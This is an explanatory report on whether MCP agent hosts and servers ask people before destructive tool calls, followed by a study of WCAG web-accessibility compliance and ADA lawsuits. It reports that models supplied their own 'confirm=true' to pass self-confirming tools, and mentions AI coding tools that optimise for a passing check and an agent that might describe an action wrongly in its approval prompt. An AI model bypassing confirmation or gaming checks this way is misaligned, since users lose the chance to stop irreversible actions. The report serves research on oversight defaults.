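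In internet standards, the capitalized word MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The developer doesn't have to publish the reason or tell users about it. A host that never asks anyone for approval can therefore still conform to MCP, despite the word "always" in the clause. According to the same page, developers may choose any interface, and the protocol doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user.

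MCP does set firm rules elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host that relays a server's question to show which server sent it, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let users review what they have typed into a form before submitting it. A host therefore has mandatory duties to its user when a server requests their GitHub username, but only a recommendation to follow when the model tries to delete their files.

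The scope of the recommendation is also unclear. The *Tools* page recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, and it does not list which operations are sensitive. A developer who prompts users only before deletions could cite the second version as justification.

The clause probably uses "should" rather than "must" because of the limits on what a protocol can govern. MCP defines messages, and the server receives the same tool call whether or not someone approved it. A strict rule would also put every unattended program, such as a nightly clean-up job, in breach of the specification.

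### Spread and governance

Anthropic released MCP as an open-source project on 25 November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 5 billion downloads of MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that handle its messages for developers. Monthly downloads rose from just over 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

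Server counts need similar care. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao et al., 2025) collected listings from six online marketplaces and found that about half were placeholders, copies or abandoned projects. Of the 8,060 valid servers that remained, more than a fifth had received no update for over a year.

Anthropic no longer runs the project alone. The maintainers adopted formal rules for proposing changes in July 2025, and in December 2025 MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. David Soria Parra, MCP's other creator, and Den Delimarsky lead the maintainers. A larger group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals go into each version. The project will publish a version every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable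 Release Cycle for MCP*).

### Which applications have an approval step

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied the host side in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped very small projects and those with fewer than 10 stars, and used a language model to pick out the 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. They read 50 of these by hand to develop a set of categories, and a second model classified the rest. They then checked the model's labels for 30 applications and found that 96.5% were correct.

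| Feature | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Uses an official SDK | 81.1% |
| Lets users enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Halts a tool call until a person approves it | 37.2% |

The gap between the SDK and approval figures is what one would expect if the need to interoperate spreads message formats but not approval steps. NextChat, for example, uses the official SDK but only logs the model's request and sends it to the tool without asking the user for approval. ChatMCP's developer wrote the message-handling code from scratch but still added a dialog box that the user must answer before the tool runs.

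The more common controls, enable/disable lists and logging, are weaker than they sound. Users set up an enable/disable list in advance, so once they have switched on a deletion tool, the model can call it any number of times. One application in five had neither such a list nor an approval step. An application counted as logging if it recorded events such as connections or errors at the normal level of detail, but a user may never open the log.

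Two features of the study affect how to read the 37.2%. About three in ten of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants for end users, and an approval step may make less sense in those. The researchers also counted any approval step in the code, whether or not it was on by default. They cited the desktop assistant 5ire as an application that requests approval before each call, but the second research team found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have read different versions, or the prompt may be off in a fresh installation.

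### Which servers ask for confirmation

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured default behaviour on both sides of the connection. They defined a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

For the servers, the researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random. A program searched the code for tools and flagged nearly 1,900 that looked destructive, using clues such as the word "delete" in a name. The researchers drew a sample of 366 of these. Two language models from different companies classified each one independently, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 269 tools classified as destructive, which the researchers weighted to represent the registry.

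To check the models' classifications, two people classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation in 58 cases. The researchers also built a test with known answers by rewriting the confirmation code or labels of 20 real tools, leaving 4 others unchanged and creating 30 artificial servers. The models classified all of them correctly. The models were less reliable at identifying destructive actions. In 5 of the 56 cases where the reviewers felt sure, the models had labelled an action destructive that the reviewers considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

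The program that flagged the tools was a bigger source of error. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. They corrected their estimates to include these:

| What the server does before running a destructive tool | Estimated share of tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
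| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but runs the tool anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, since the interval for the first row alone is 43% to 88%.

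The self-confirming tools look safer than they are. Such a tool typically rejects a call unless it includes a setting like "confirm=true", but the model can add that setting itself. Yao and colleagues tried this with a test server whose only destructive tool deleted a note. On five hosts, the model supplied the confirmation.

Few servers use elicitation, and most of those that do will still act when it is unavailable. The researchers read every repository in the sample that mentioned the feature and found 168 destructive tools that ask for the user's approval by default. If the host can't relay the request, 30 of these tools run anyway, 100 accept a confirmation that the model can give itself, and only 38 refuse to run.

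### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 agent SDKs, which are kits for building agents. Unlike MCP's official SDKs, which only handle messages, an agent SDK runs the whole loop in which a model picks a tool, calls it and reads the result. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent, from a different company, traced 20 of the hosts again and got the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts against their test server, and the approval behaviour matched what the agents had found in the code.

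By default, 32 of the 41 hosts had no approval step. These were all 16 agent SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including the coding assistant Cline and the workflow platform n8n. Seven applications, including Microsoft's editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI, prompted the user before ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's labels to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code used a language model.

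Labels made little difference otherwise. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts, because they either prompted anyway or never prompted. VS Code skipped its prompt for tools marked read-only. The Model Context Protocol maintainers had described confirmation prompts as the most common use of labels. That may be true of hosts that use labels, but few in this sample did.

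### How often neither side asks

A destructive call goes ahead unapproved only if both sides let it through, so Yao and colleagues paired every destructive tool in their sample with every host. Each of the 25 applications counts equally and so accounts for 4% of the pairs. The 16 that never ask account for 64%. Servers make up for this in 3.3% of pairs: they ask through elicitation in 2.0%, ask through another channel such as a web page in 0.9%, and refuse in 0.4%. Subtracting these gives the share of pairs with no approval step, in percentage points:

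64 − (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 60.7

The host's default determines almost all of the result, and the servers together change it by about three points. Including the agent SDKs raises the unapproved share to 74.9%.

These shares depend heavily on which hosts the researchers picked. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share among applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. That is almost the same as the 47.4% (25/32 of 60.7%) expected if those seven let nothing through unapproved. The closed-source applications in the sample therefore appear to do much better than the open-source ones. However, the researchers had to rely on documentation for these seven, which is also a limitation of the AI Agent Index.

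A low unapproved share doesn't mean that a person sees every call, because the researchers put calls reviewed by Qwen Code's language model in a separate category from unapproved calls. Claude Code and Cursor now start many new users on similar automated review.

The shares also don't reflect typical use, because they count an obscure application as much as VS Code, and a tool that agents call every minute as much as one they never use. Users can also turn approval on, or turn it off by clicking "always allow." Yao and colleagues point out that they measured whether a prompt exists, not whether anyone reads it, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

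### What other defaults would change

Yao and colleagues then recalculated the results for three changes in behaviour. The table gives their figures for the 25 open-source applications. The last column covers tools that the search program flagged as possibly destructive but that were not.

| Change | Destructive, runs unapproved | Destructive, server refuses | Harmless, user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
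| No change | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

(The table counts refusals even where the host's user had already approved the call, so its starting figure is 0.7%, not the 0.4% used above.)

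Better host support for elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question through the host, would achieve little because so few servers use it. Requiring every destructive tool to get the user's approval this way before running would stop all unapproved calls, but most hosts can't relay the question, so most of these tools would stop working. Some would fail even after the user had approved the call in the host, because the server can't detect that approval.

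Prompting for every tool except those marked as safe works far better, and it matches MCP's rule that an unlabelled tool counts as destructive. Most of the remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools mislabelled as read-only or non-destructive. The true figure is probably higher. Across all 41 hosts, it rises to at least 10.6% once the estimate includes destructive tools that the search program missed. The calculation also assumes that servers label their tools honestly, but a malicious server could label any tool as safe.

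The drawback is a large increase in pointless prompts, which would appear in 82.6% of pairs involving a harmless flagged tool, up from 32.5%. That figure excludes tools that never looked destructive. Many servers come without labels, so an ordinary search tool could also trigger a prompt. People who already approve nearly everything would have even more reason to stop reading the prompts.

Server developers could reduce the number by labelling their read-only tools, as the maintainers already urge them to do. This usually takes one line of code per tool. But most hosts ignore the labels, so server developers have little reason to add them. Host developers, in turn, have little to gain from using labels that most servers leave out.

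### Why each side leaves it to the other

Developers on both sides can give a sensible reason for not asking the user for approval. The makers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". If the host does prompt, a second question from the server only annoys the user. A server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs large numbers of programs across many machines, has optional confirmation rules, but by default it proceeds if the host can't relay the question.

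The makers of agent SDKs leave human approval to the developers who use them. An SDK has no user interface of its own, and its maker doesn't know whether the finished product will be a chat window or an overnight script. Of the 16 SDKs, 7 include a dedicated approval option that is off by default, 5 others let developers insert their own check before a tool call, and 4 offer neither. Application developers who assume that the SDK or the server handles approval will usually be wrong.

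Yao and colleagues describe a database server with a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool uses the protocol's elicitation feature to ask the user for confirmation, but goes ahead if the host doesn't support that feature. Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls by default. With any of these hosts, the tool therefore deletes the database without asking the user, even though the server's developer included a confirmation question.

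The problem arises because a server can't detect whether the host has asked the user for approval. Yao and colleagues propose that hosts declare whether they do, just as they already declare support for elicitation. A server could then run the tool for a host that obtains approval and refuse one that doesn't. This would avoid both double prompts and needless refusals, provided that the declarations were accurate. But if a host made the declaration after its user had clicked "always allow", the server would run the tool without any person having seen the call.

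### Changes to the specification since 2024

The approval clause has kept the same wording from the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), to the current version of July 2026. The maintainers have added related features, with tool labels in March 2025 and elicitation in June 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July revisions, which include a new way of delivering servers' questions. None of them alters the clause or lets a host declare that it obtains approval. The July version includes an error code for a missing host feature, which a server could presumably use when it refuses to run a tool.

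*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) sets five priorities for the next versions: messaging between agents, the transport layer, agent identity and enterprise security, improvements to MCP's basic features, and easier SDKs. Human approval is not among them, though work on security or the basic features could still affect it. In March, five proposals for new labels or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking sensitive data and untrusted content. Such labels could help a host determine when to request approval, but would not require it to do so.

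On the project's regular timetable, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release. A change to the approval rules would have to be final by about mid-January 2027 to be included in the March release, and would otherwise wait until September.

If the clause were rewritten with MUST, a customer could tell a supplier that its product broke the specification, and a purchasing contract could refer to the rule. But the messages a host sends wouldn't be enough to check compliance, so someone would have to install the host and try it, or read its code as Yao and colleagues did. Makers of unattended agents would also need an exemption, and a broad one could cover most of the hosts that don't prompt for approval today.

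### Spreading a safer default through shared software

Human approval could spread without thousands of developers each deciding to add it, because many agents are built on a small number of SDKs and developers tend to keep the default settings. If the 16 agent SDKs shipped with approval switched on, new applications built with them would require human approval before tool calls unless their developers removed the step. Seven of the SDKs already include an approval option, so their makers would only have to turn it on by default. There is a similar hope that website frameworks can spread accessibility through their defaults.

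Guo and colleagues found a similar concentration among servers, with most Java servers depending on the Spring libraries. One flaw could spread to many servers, which they regard as a danger, but a fix could spread the same way.

Relatively few companies would have to agree. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all take part in the MCP group working on tool labels, and all build both hosts and servers. Several also publish agent SDKs, so they could change a default without waiting for a new version of the specification.

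MCP's official SDKs are used even more widely, by four in five of the applications Majeed and colleagues studied. But these libraries only pass messages and can't show an approval prompt. At most, they could block a call until the developer supplied a function for approving it, and a hurried developer could write one that approves every call. The change also wouldn't affect existing applications until their developers upgraded.

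The commercial case against turning approval on by default is strong. According to the MCP maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while companies buying agents want more detailed labels than MCP now offers. Developers choose the kits, so a kit maker that turns approval on alone risks losing them to a rival whose first demonstration runs without stopping. Only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's mode that restricts agents to reading data, which suggests that users' demand for tighter limits is modest too.

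Unattended work is a harder problem. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI with no user present, it did not delete the test note because no one could approve the deletion. That is the safe outcome, but it means a company could not rely on a deletion scheduled for midnight. Kit makers could offer a separate setting for unattended use, in which the developer lists the permitted actions in advance, but developers in a hurry might then choose that setting for everything.

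Some of the resistance also has merit on safety grounds. Sandboxes and undo windows like Railway's protect even users who approve without reading, so a kit maker could reasonably limit approval prompts to actions that neither covers, such as payments and outgoing messages. This default would be narrower than the one Yao and colleagues modelled and would interrupt users less, but it would depend on accurate labels or on the kit maker's own list of dangerous tools.

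Downstream developers can also remove a default. Gemini CLI prompts the user for approval before every MCP call by default. Qwen Code's developers started from a copy of Gemini CLI's code, but in their version a language model decides whether to approve calls.

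## Web accessibility guidelines and how far websites follow them

The hope that shared software will spread good practice through its defaults predates AI agents. On 5 May 1999, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, released the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of requirements for making websites usable by disabled people. W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, expected some of the requirements to become unnecessary "once authoring tools do them automatically" and said the guidelines did not set a very high bar technologically (W3C, 1999). In 2026, an automated scan still found accessibility failures on 95.9% of popular home pages.

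### From checkpoints to testable criteria

Disabled people use the web in different ways. A blind person may use a screen reader, software that turns a page into speech or braille. A deaf person needs captions, and someone who can't control a mouse may do everything from the keyboard. The 1999 guidelines came with a checklist of specific points for developers, sorted into three levels of priority.

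Microsoft, IBM, Sun Microsystems and Boeing publicly endorsed the standard on the day it came out. IBM reported that it had already applied most of the checklist to its website. Boeing admitted that it did not yet fully comply, but expected the guidelines to help it do so.

Some of the early checkpoints were open to interpretation. For example, *List of Checkpoints for Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (Chisholm, Vanderheiden and Jacobs, eds., 1999) called for sufficient colour contrast but gave no figure. WCAG 2 (2008) replaced the checkpoints with success criteria, each worded so that a tester can decide whether a page meets it. Each criterion has a level of A, AA or AAA. Laws and contracts usually specify level AA, which requires a page to meet all the A and AA criteria.

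### One criterion in numbers

The criterion on text contrast belongs to level AA. Ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, where

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, the highest possible ratio, and two identical colours give 1.

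Suppose a designer puts grey text on a white page. The grey that web designers write as #777777 has a luminance of about 0.1845, and the next shade darker, #767676, has one of about 0.1812:

- #777777: 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48, which fails
- #767676: 1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54, which passes

Few people could tell these greys apart, but the threshold is strict. Testers may not round the result, so even 4.499 fails.

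W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains why the minimum contrast ratio for most text is 4.5 to 1. Older standards for displays set 3 to 1 as the minimum for people with ordinary vision. Someone with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, needs roughly 1.5 times as much contrast, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives about 7 to 1, the AAA requirement. Large text needs only 3 to 1 because its thicker strokes are easier to read. Logos, pure decoration and inactive buttons are exempt.

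Text can pass this test and still be hard to read, because testers are supposed to use the colour specified in the code, and a browser may draw a very thin font much fainter than that. W3C encourages designers to choose thicker fonts or stronger colours in such cases but does not require it. Even so, a developer and a customer who disagree about a shade of grey can settle the matter in seconds, but they would have no such quick way to settle which actions are covered by MCP's recommendation to confirm "sensitive operations".

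### Scanning a million home pages

Exact criteria also let outsiders check websites without the owners' help. WebAIM, a non-profit based at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the top million websites every year since 2019. Its tool, WAVE, loads each page, applies its scripts and styles, and searches the resulting code for barriers. WebAIM counts a barrier as an error only if it has a notable effect on users and is very likely to be a level A or AA failure.

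Software can calculate a contrast ratio or detect that an image has no text alternative, but it can't reliably determine whether the text describes the image or whether a customer can complete an order using only the keyboard. WebAIM (2019) estimated that software can detect around 25% of possible failures, so the published failure rates are minimums. It thought that the share of home pages that fully conformed might be below 1%.

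| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | first scan |
| 2020 | 98.1% | +0.3 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | −0.7 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | −0.6 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | −0.5 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | −0.4 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | −1.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | +1.1 |

*This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) suggests that a statistician would probably treat the latest rise as normal variation. The rise can't be sampling error, which would be only a few hundredths of a percentage point for a million pages. But the list of websites has changed. WebAIM combined two rankings of popular sites in 2019, used a different combination in 2022, and had switched to the Tranco ranking by 2025. A change of one point in either direction could partly reflect which sites made the list.

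A single word in pale text is enough to make a page fail, so the number of errors per page gives a fuller picture. WebAIM reports an average of 56.8 errors in 2024, 51 in 2025 and 56.1 in 2026, so the latest increase reversed most of the previous year's improvement. According to WebAIM (2025), about a third of home pages had ten or fewer errors, far fewer than average, and the gap between pages had widened over several years as the better ones improved and the worst deteriorated.

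*State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) also found poor results, using a different tool from WAVE and testing online shops' product pages instead of home pages. The tool detected at least one level A or AA failure on 96% of the 59,400 pages tested. It detected a problem in its most serious category, such as one that could stop a customer selecting a buying option, on 64%.

### Six common errors

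Six types of error have accounted for about 96% of the errors WAVE detects, and they have been the most common since the first scan. Wissiak reviews the 2026 rates in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* and concludes that most websites are simply unfinished.

| Error | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image with no text alternative | 68.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
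| Form field with no label | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Link with no text | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button with no text | 25.0% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Page language not specified | 33.1% | 15.8% | 13.5% |

Most of these problems are easy to fix, but they cause trouble for users. A blind customer may hear "edit, blank" and have to guess whether an unlabelled field is for a name or a card number. A screen reader may announce a shopping basket icon with no text as just "button". If the page doesn't specify its language, the screen reader may pronounce French words with English rules.

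The last of the six errors, failing to specify a page's language, has fallen furthest, by more than half since 2019. One likely reason is that a developer can specify the language once, in a template that every page uses, and some publishing systems do it automatically. This is the kind of improvement Berners-Lee had in mind. Text alternatives, however, need a new decision for every picture, and color contrast can change whenever someone redesigns the brand.

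### Markup meant to help screen readers

Developers sometimes also add markup mainly for accessibility. ARIA, short for Accessible Rich Internet Applications, is a set of code attributes that give screen readers an element's name, role and current state. It is useful for elements that ordinary web code doesn't provide, such as a custom menu that opens and closes.

ARIA changes what a screen reader announces, but not how an element behaves. If a developer marks a plain box as a button, a blind user hears "button", but pressing Enter does nothing unless the developer has also written code to respond to the key.

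In the 2025 scan, 79.4% of home pages used ARIA, and the number of ARIA attributes per page was nearly five times as high as in 2019. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages without it. At first sight, developers seem to be putting a lot of effort into accessibility and making it worse.

The comparison does not show that ARIA causes errors, because developers have most reason to use it on pages with menus, pop-ups and other custom parts, where there are more opportunities for mistakes of every kind. Much of what WAVE counts, such as pale text, is unrelated to ARIA. WebAIM warns that pages using ARIA are more complex. It also found that errors increased with the number of ARIA attributes, but complexity would produce that pattern too. A fair test would compare pages with the same features, or the same page before and after a developer added ARIA.

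The 2026 results are another reason for caution. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives averages of 59.1 errors on pages with ARIA and 42 on pages without it. The gap shrank from 30 errors to about 17 in a year, almost entirely because the average for pages without ARIA rose. A change in which pages belong to each group seems a more likely explanation for that rise than ARIA, which can't cause errors on pages that don't use it.

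Individual components provide better evidence of harm. In 2025, 35% of menus built with ARIA created barriers because they lacked the other markup and behaviour such menus need. The faulty ARIA itself causes these barriers, but only 4.5% of home pages had such a menu.

Automated scans can also pass incorrect ARIA. If a developer labels an unlabelled search field "email address", WAVE counts one fewer error, but the label misleads blind visitors. AI coding tools may make this more common. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) quotes Andrew Chung, chief product officer of the accessibility company Level Access, who wrote that these tools "optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience". Level Access sells testing tools, but the risk applies to any standard that inspectors check mainly by machine. An AI agent, for example, could show an approval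 prompt on time but describe the action wrongly.

### Government sites and shops

How closely a website follows accessibility guidelines depends heavily on who runs it. The table shows the average number of errors per home page for some groups of websites in 2025.

| Home pages | Errors per page |
|---|---|
| US government addresses (.gov) | 19.6 |
| US university and college addresses (.edu) | 23.6 |
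| Government sites worldwide | 37.2 |
| All pages | 51.0 |
| Sports | 66.3 |
| Shopping | 71.2 |

Legal duties may partly explain the low .gov figure, since a law known as Section 508 requires US federal agencies to make their technology accessible. But the threat of legal action is evidently not enough by itself, because shops in the United States face accessibility lawsuits and still do badly. Government pages also differ from shop pages, which tend to be full of product pictures and advertising. Pages that used the Criteo advertising network, for example, averaged 80.7 errors.

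The change over time is more persuasive than the gap between sectors because it compares government pages with earlier government pages. The average number of errors on .gov pages fell by 36% in six years, from 30.5 in 2019, while the average for all pages fell by 14%. Simple content might explain why government pages had fewer errors to begin with, but not why they improved faster. Changes in which sites were scanned might account for some of the difference, as the 2025 scan included only about 2,000 .gov pages.

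Accessibility also worsened on government websites in 2026. Stephenson (2026) reports in *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* that government websites worldwide averaged 42.4 errors, 14% more than the year before but still 24.4% below the overall average. In *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) cite Britain, where the Government Digital Service monitors public-sector websites, as evidence that testing and accountability lead to improvement. They work for a consultancy that sells accessibility services, and they give no figures for the effect.

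Companies that take compliance seriously in one area may do so in others. Home pages using OneTrust, a tool for complying with cookie rules, averaged 36.8 accessibility errors in 2025, and WebAIM suggests that privacy and accessibility practices may be related. A plausible explanation is that firms with the money and staff to buy compliance software also have someone checking the rest of the website. The tool itself is unlikely to have fixed problems such as low-contrast text.

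### Whether good defaults carry over

Most developers build pages from software that other people wrote, and WebAIM's results vary widely by tool. In 2025, pages made with the site builder Webflow averaged 28.4 errors, against 50.0 for WordPress, the most common publishing system in the scan. These averages do not necessarily rank the tools' defaults.

A platform's average error count depends partly on what its sites are used for, as online shops show. WooCommerce is an add-on that turns a WordPress site into a shop. Its pages averaged 75.6 errors, about 50% more than WordPress pages in general, although the underlying system is the same. Shopify, a separate service for running shops, averaged 69.6, far more than Webflow but slightly fewer than the 71.2 for all shopping sites. Magento averaged 85.4, well above other shops, so the platform may have a problem, unless it attracts larger and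 more complicated shops.

Pages built with React, a popular toolkit for building interfaces, had about 10% more errors than average in 2019 and 17% fewer in 2025. Wissiak credits better documentation and tools that catch mistakes before release. If so, improving the kits developers use to build agents might improve the agents too. But React's use also grew from about 32,000 of the million home pages to 79,000 over those years, and the newer users may have been more careful.

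Pages built with Bootstrap, a widely used kit of ready-made buttons, menus and forms, showed no such improvement, averaging 64.3 errors in 2019 and 63.2 in 2025. The makers of SweetAlert2, a library for pop-up messages, advertise it as accessible, yet Wissiak found that pages using it had 81% more errors than average in 2026. The claim could still be true, because the errors may come from other parts of those pages, such as product photos that the site's owner left without descriptions.

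A shared component can improve accessibility only in the parts of a website it controls. Its maker can write the keyboard behaviour of a menu once, and everyone who uses the menu unchanged will get it. The maker can also have the software reject a button with no label, but it would still accept an unhelpful label such as "button". A component kit can come with readable colours, but many companies will replace them with their own. The person who uploads a photograph has to describe it, or at least check a description written by an AI tool.

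If approval steps for AI agents spread through shared kits, they are likely to have the same limits. The maker of an agent SDK can make the software halt before a deletion, but whether the prompt explains what will be lost depends largely on another developer's description of the tool.

WebAIM's figures can't show how much the best component libraries improve accessibility, because developers choose their own tools. Researchers could find out by giving similar teams the same website to build, assigning each team a library at random, and asking disabled people to use the finished sites. A second test a year later, after the teams had customised everything, would also be useful.

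### Why developers leave the errors in place

Many developers know what accessibility requires. *State of HTML 2026で見る、Webアクセシビリティの現在地* (中村, 2026) summarises an annual survey in which 91% of responding web developers said they wrote descriptive text alternatives, 87% labelled form fields and 75% ensured sufficient contrast. Failures in these practices are three of the six errors that make up most of WebAIM's results.

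The survey and the scan measure different things. Developers who answer a long questionnaire about web code are probably keener than most, and a designer or marketing department often chooses the colours. Still, the average home page in 2026 had 34 instances of low-contrast text, which are hard to explain as occasional mistakes.

Lack of testing is part of the explanation. A third of respondents said they used no screen reader to check their work, and 19% used no accessibility testing tool. The most common answer about screen readers was Chrome DevTools, which is not a screen reader. When about 340 developers described their biggest difficulty with accessibility, they most often named implementation, followed by a mix of problems that included their employers, their training and WCAG itself.

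Level Access surveyed 2,530 digital professionals in the United States, Britain and Europe. McSaveney reports that 51% of those using AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. Organisations that were improving on every accessibility measure they tracked used AI only slightly more than the rest. They stood out for their training, governance and sharing of responsibility between teams. Level Access sells accessibility services, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, though the finding also fits the results for government sites.

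WebAIM thinks AI-assisted coding probably contributed to the 2026 setback, along with heavier use of third-party code libraries. Developers in the State of HTML survey had a more favorable view of AI assistance, with 47% thinking it had a positive effect on accessibility and 29% a negative one. Both views are hard to test because, according to HTTP Archive, there is no reliable way to tell which websites AI helped to build.

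Incentives may matter more than any of this. WebAIM argues that barriers persist partly because organisations can easily overlook how disabled people are affected. A shop owner can look at the shop's website every day without noticing anything wrong, and Davies observes that customers who get stuck usually leave without complaining. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar reason to neglect emissions. Makers of AI agents have a somewhat stronger incentive to prevent harm, because an agent that deletes the wrong database harms a paying customer.

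### Whether the web would be worse without WCAG

The failure rate has barely changed since 2019, but the pages now contain far more elements, such as images, links, buttons and blocks of text. Each additional element is another place where an error can occur.

| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements per page | 782 | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per page | 59.6 | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
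| Errors per 100 elements | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

(Several summaries of the 2026 results describe pages as having grown by 22.5% in a single year. That is the increase since 2024. Since 2025 it has been 14%.)

The error rate per element has therefore almost halved, and it fell slightly even in 2026. If developers had kept making mistakes at the 2019 rate, the average page would now have about 110 errors, nearly twice the actual number. On this view, WCAG has helped developers avoid many errors, though the headline figures don't show it.

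WebAIM is right to distrust the error rate per page element, since many elements are invisible containers that developers use for layout. Adding a few hundred of them lowers the rate without removing any accessibility barriers.

Images and form fields allow a better comparison because extra containers do not affect them. The share of images without a text alternative fell from 33.6% in 2019 to 18.5% in 2025. The share of form fields without a label fell from 59% to 34.2%, although WebAIM's later count also accepted a type of label that the first report had not mentioned. Developers seem to be handling these items better. But the average number of images per page rose from 37 to 59, so the number without a text alternative fell only from about 12 to 11.

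For someone trying to book a train, the number of barriers matters more than the rate, and one unlabelled field in the wrong place can prevent the booking. Scans do not record whether anyone completes the task. In a survey of disabled people's experiences online by Lancaster and Cutmore's consultancy, one respondent described often finishing a task only through extra effort and workarounds. In WebAIM's 2026 survey of screen reader users, which had 1,780 respondents, 84% thought that more accessible websites would do more for accessibility than better assistive technology, according to Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026).

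It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to WCAG. Search engines use the text alternatives of images, which gives shops a commercial reason to write them. Publishing systems now ask for this text when someone uploads an image, but their makers may have added that feature because of WCAG. WebAIM's first scan came 20 years after the guidelines, so there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. The faster progress of .gov sites is probably the best evidence that the standard has helped, but the law requires those sites to follow it.

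## Lawsuits over inaccessible websites and the software sold to avoid them

Section 508 binds US federal agencies but not private companies. A blind customer who can't use a shop's website must rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a civil rights law from 1990, and usually has to sue. Plaintiffs now file thousands of these suits a year, and software companies sell products that they promise will prevent them.

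### How a 1990 law reaches websites

Title III of the ADA prohibits disability discrimination by places of public accommodation, meaning almost every business open to the public. Its text does not mention websites, but it requires businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers, without specifying how. The Department of Justice, which writes the regulations, has never issued a technical standard for private websites, according to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. The department began work on web rules in 2010. It adopted WCAG for state and local governments in 2024 but has paused the rules for private businesses indefinitely.

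WCAG reached private companies anyway, mostly as a remedy in lawsuits. A plaintiff first has to show that the website shut them out. The judge, or the lawyers drafting a settlement, then need an instruction precise enough to check, and WCAG is the obvious choice. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* calls WCAG the courts' de facto standard.

In 2016, for example, Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued the pizza chain Domino's because he could not order through its website or app with his screen reader. He asked the court to make Domino's follow WCAG 2.0. Domino's replied that holding a company to a standard the government had never adopted would be unfair. A district judge agreed and dismissed the case in 2017.

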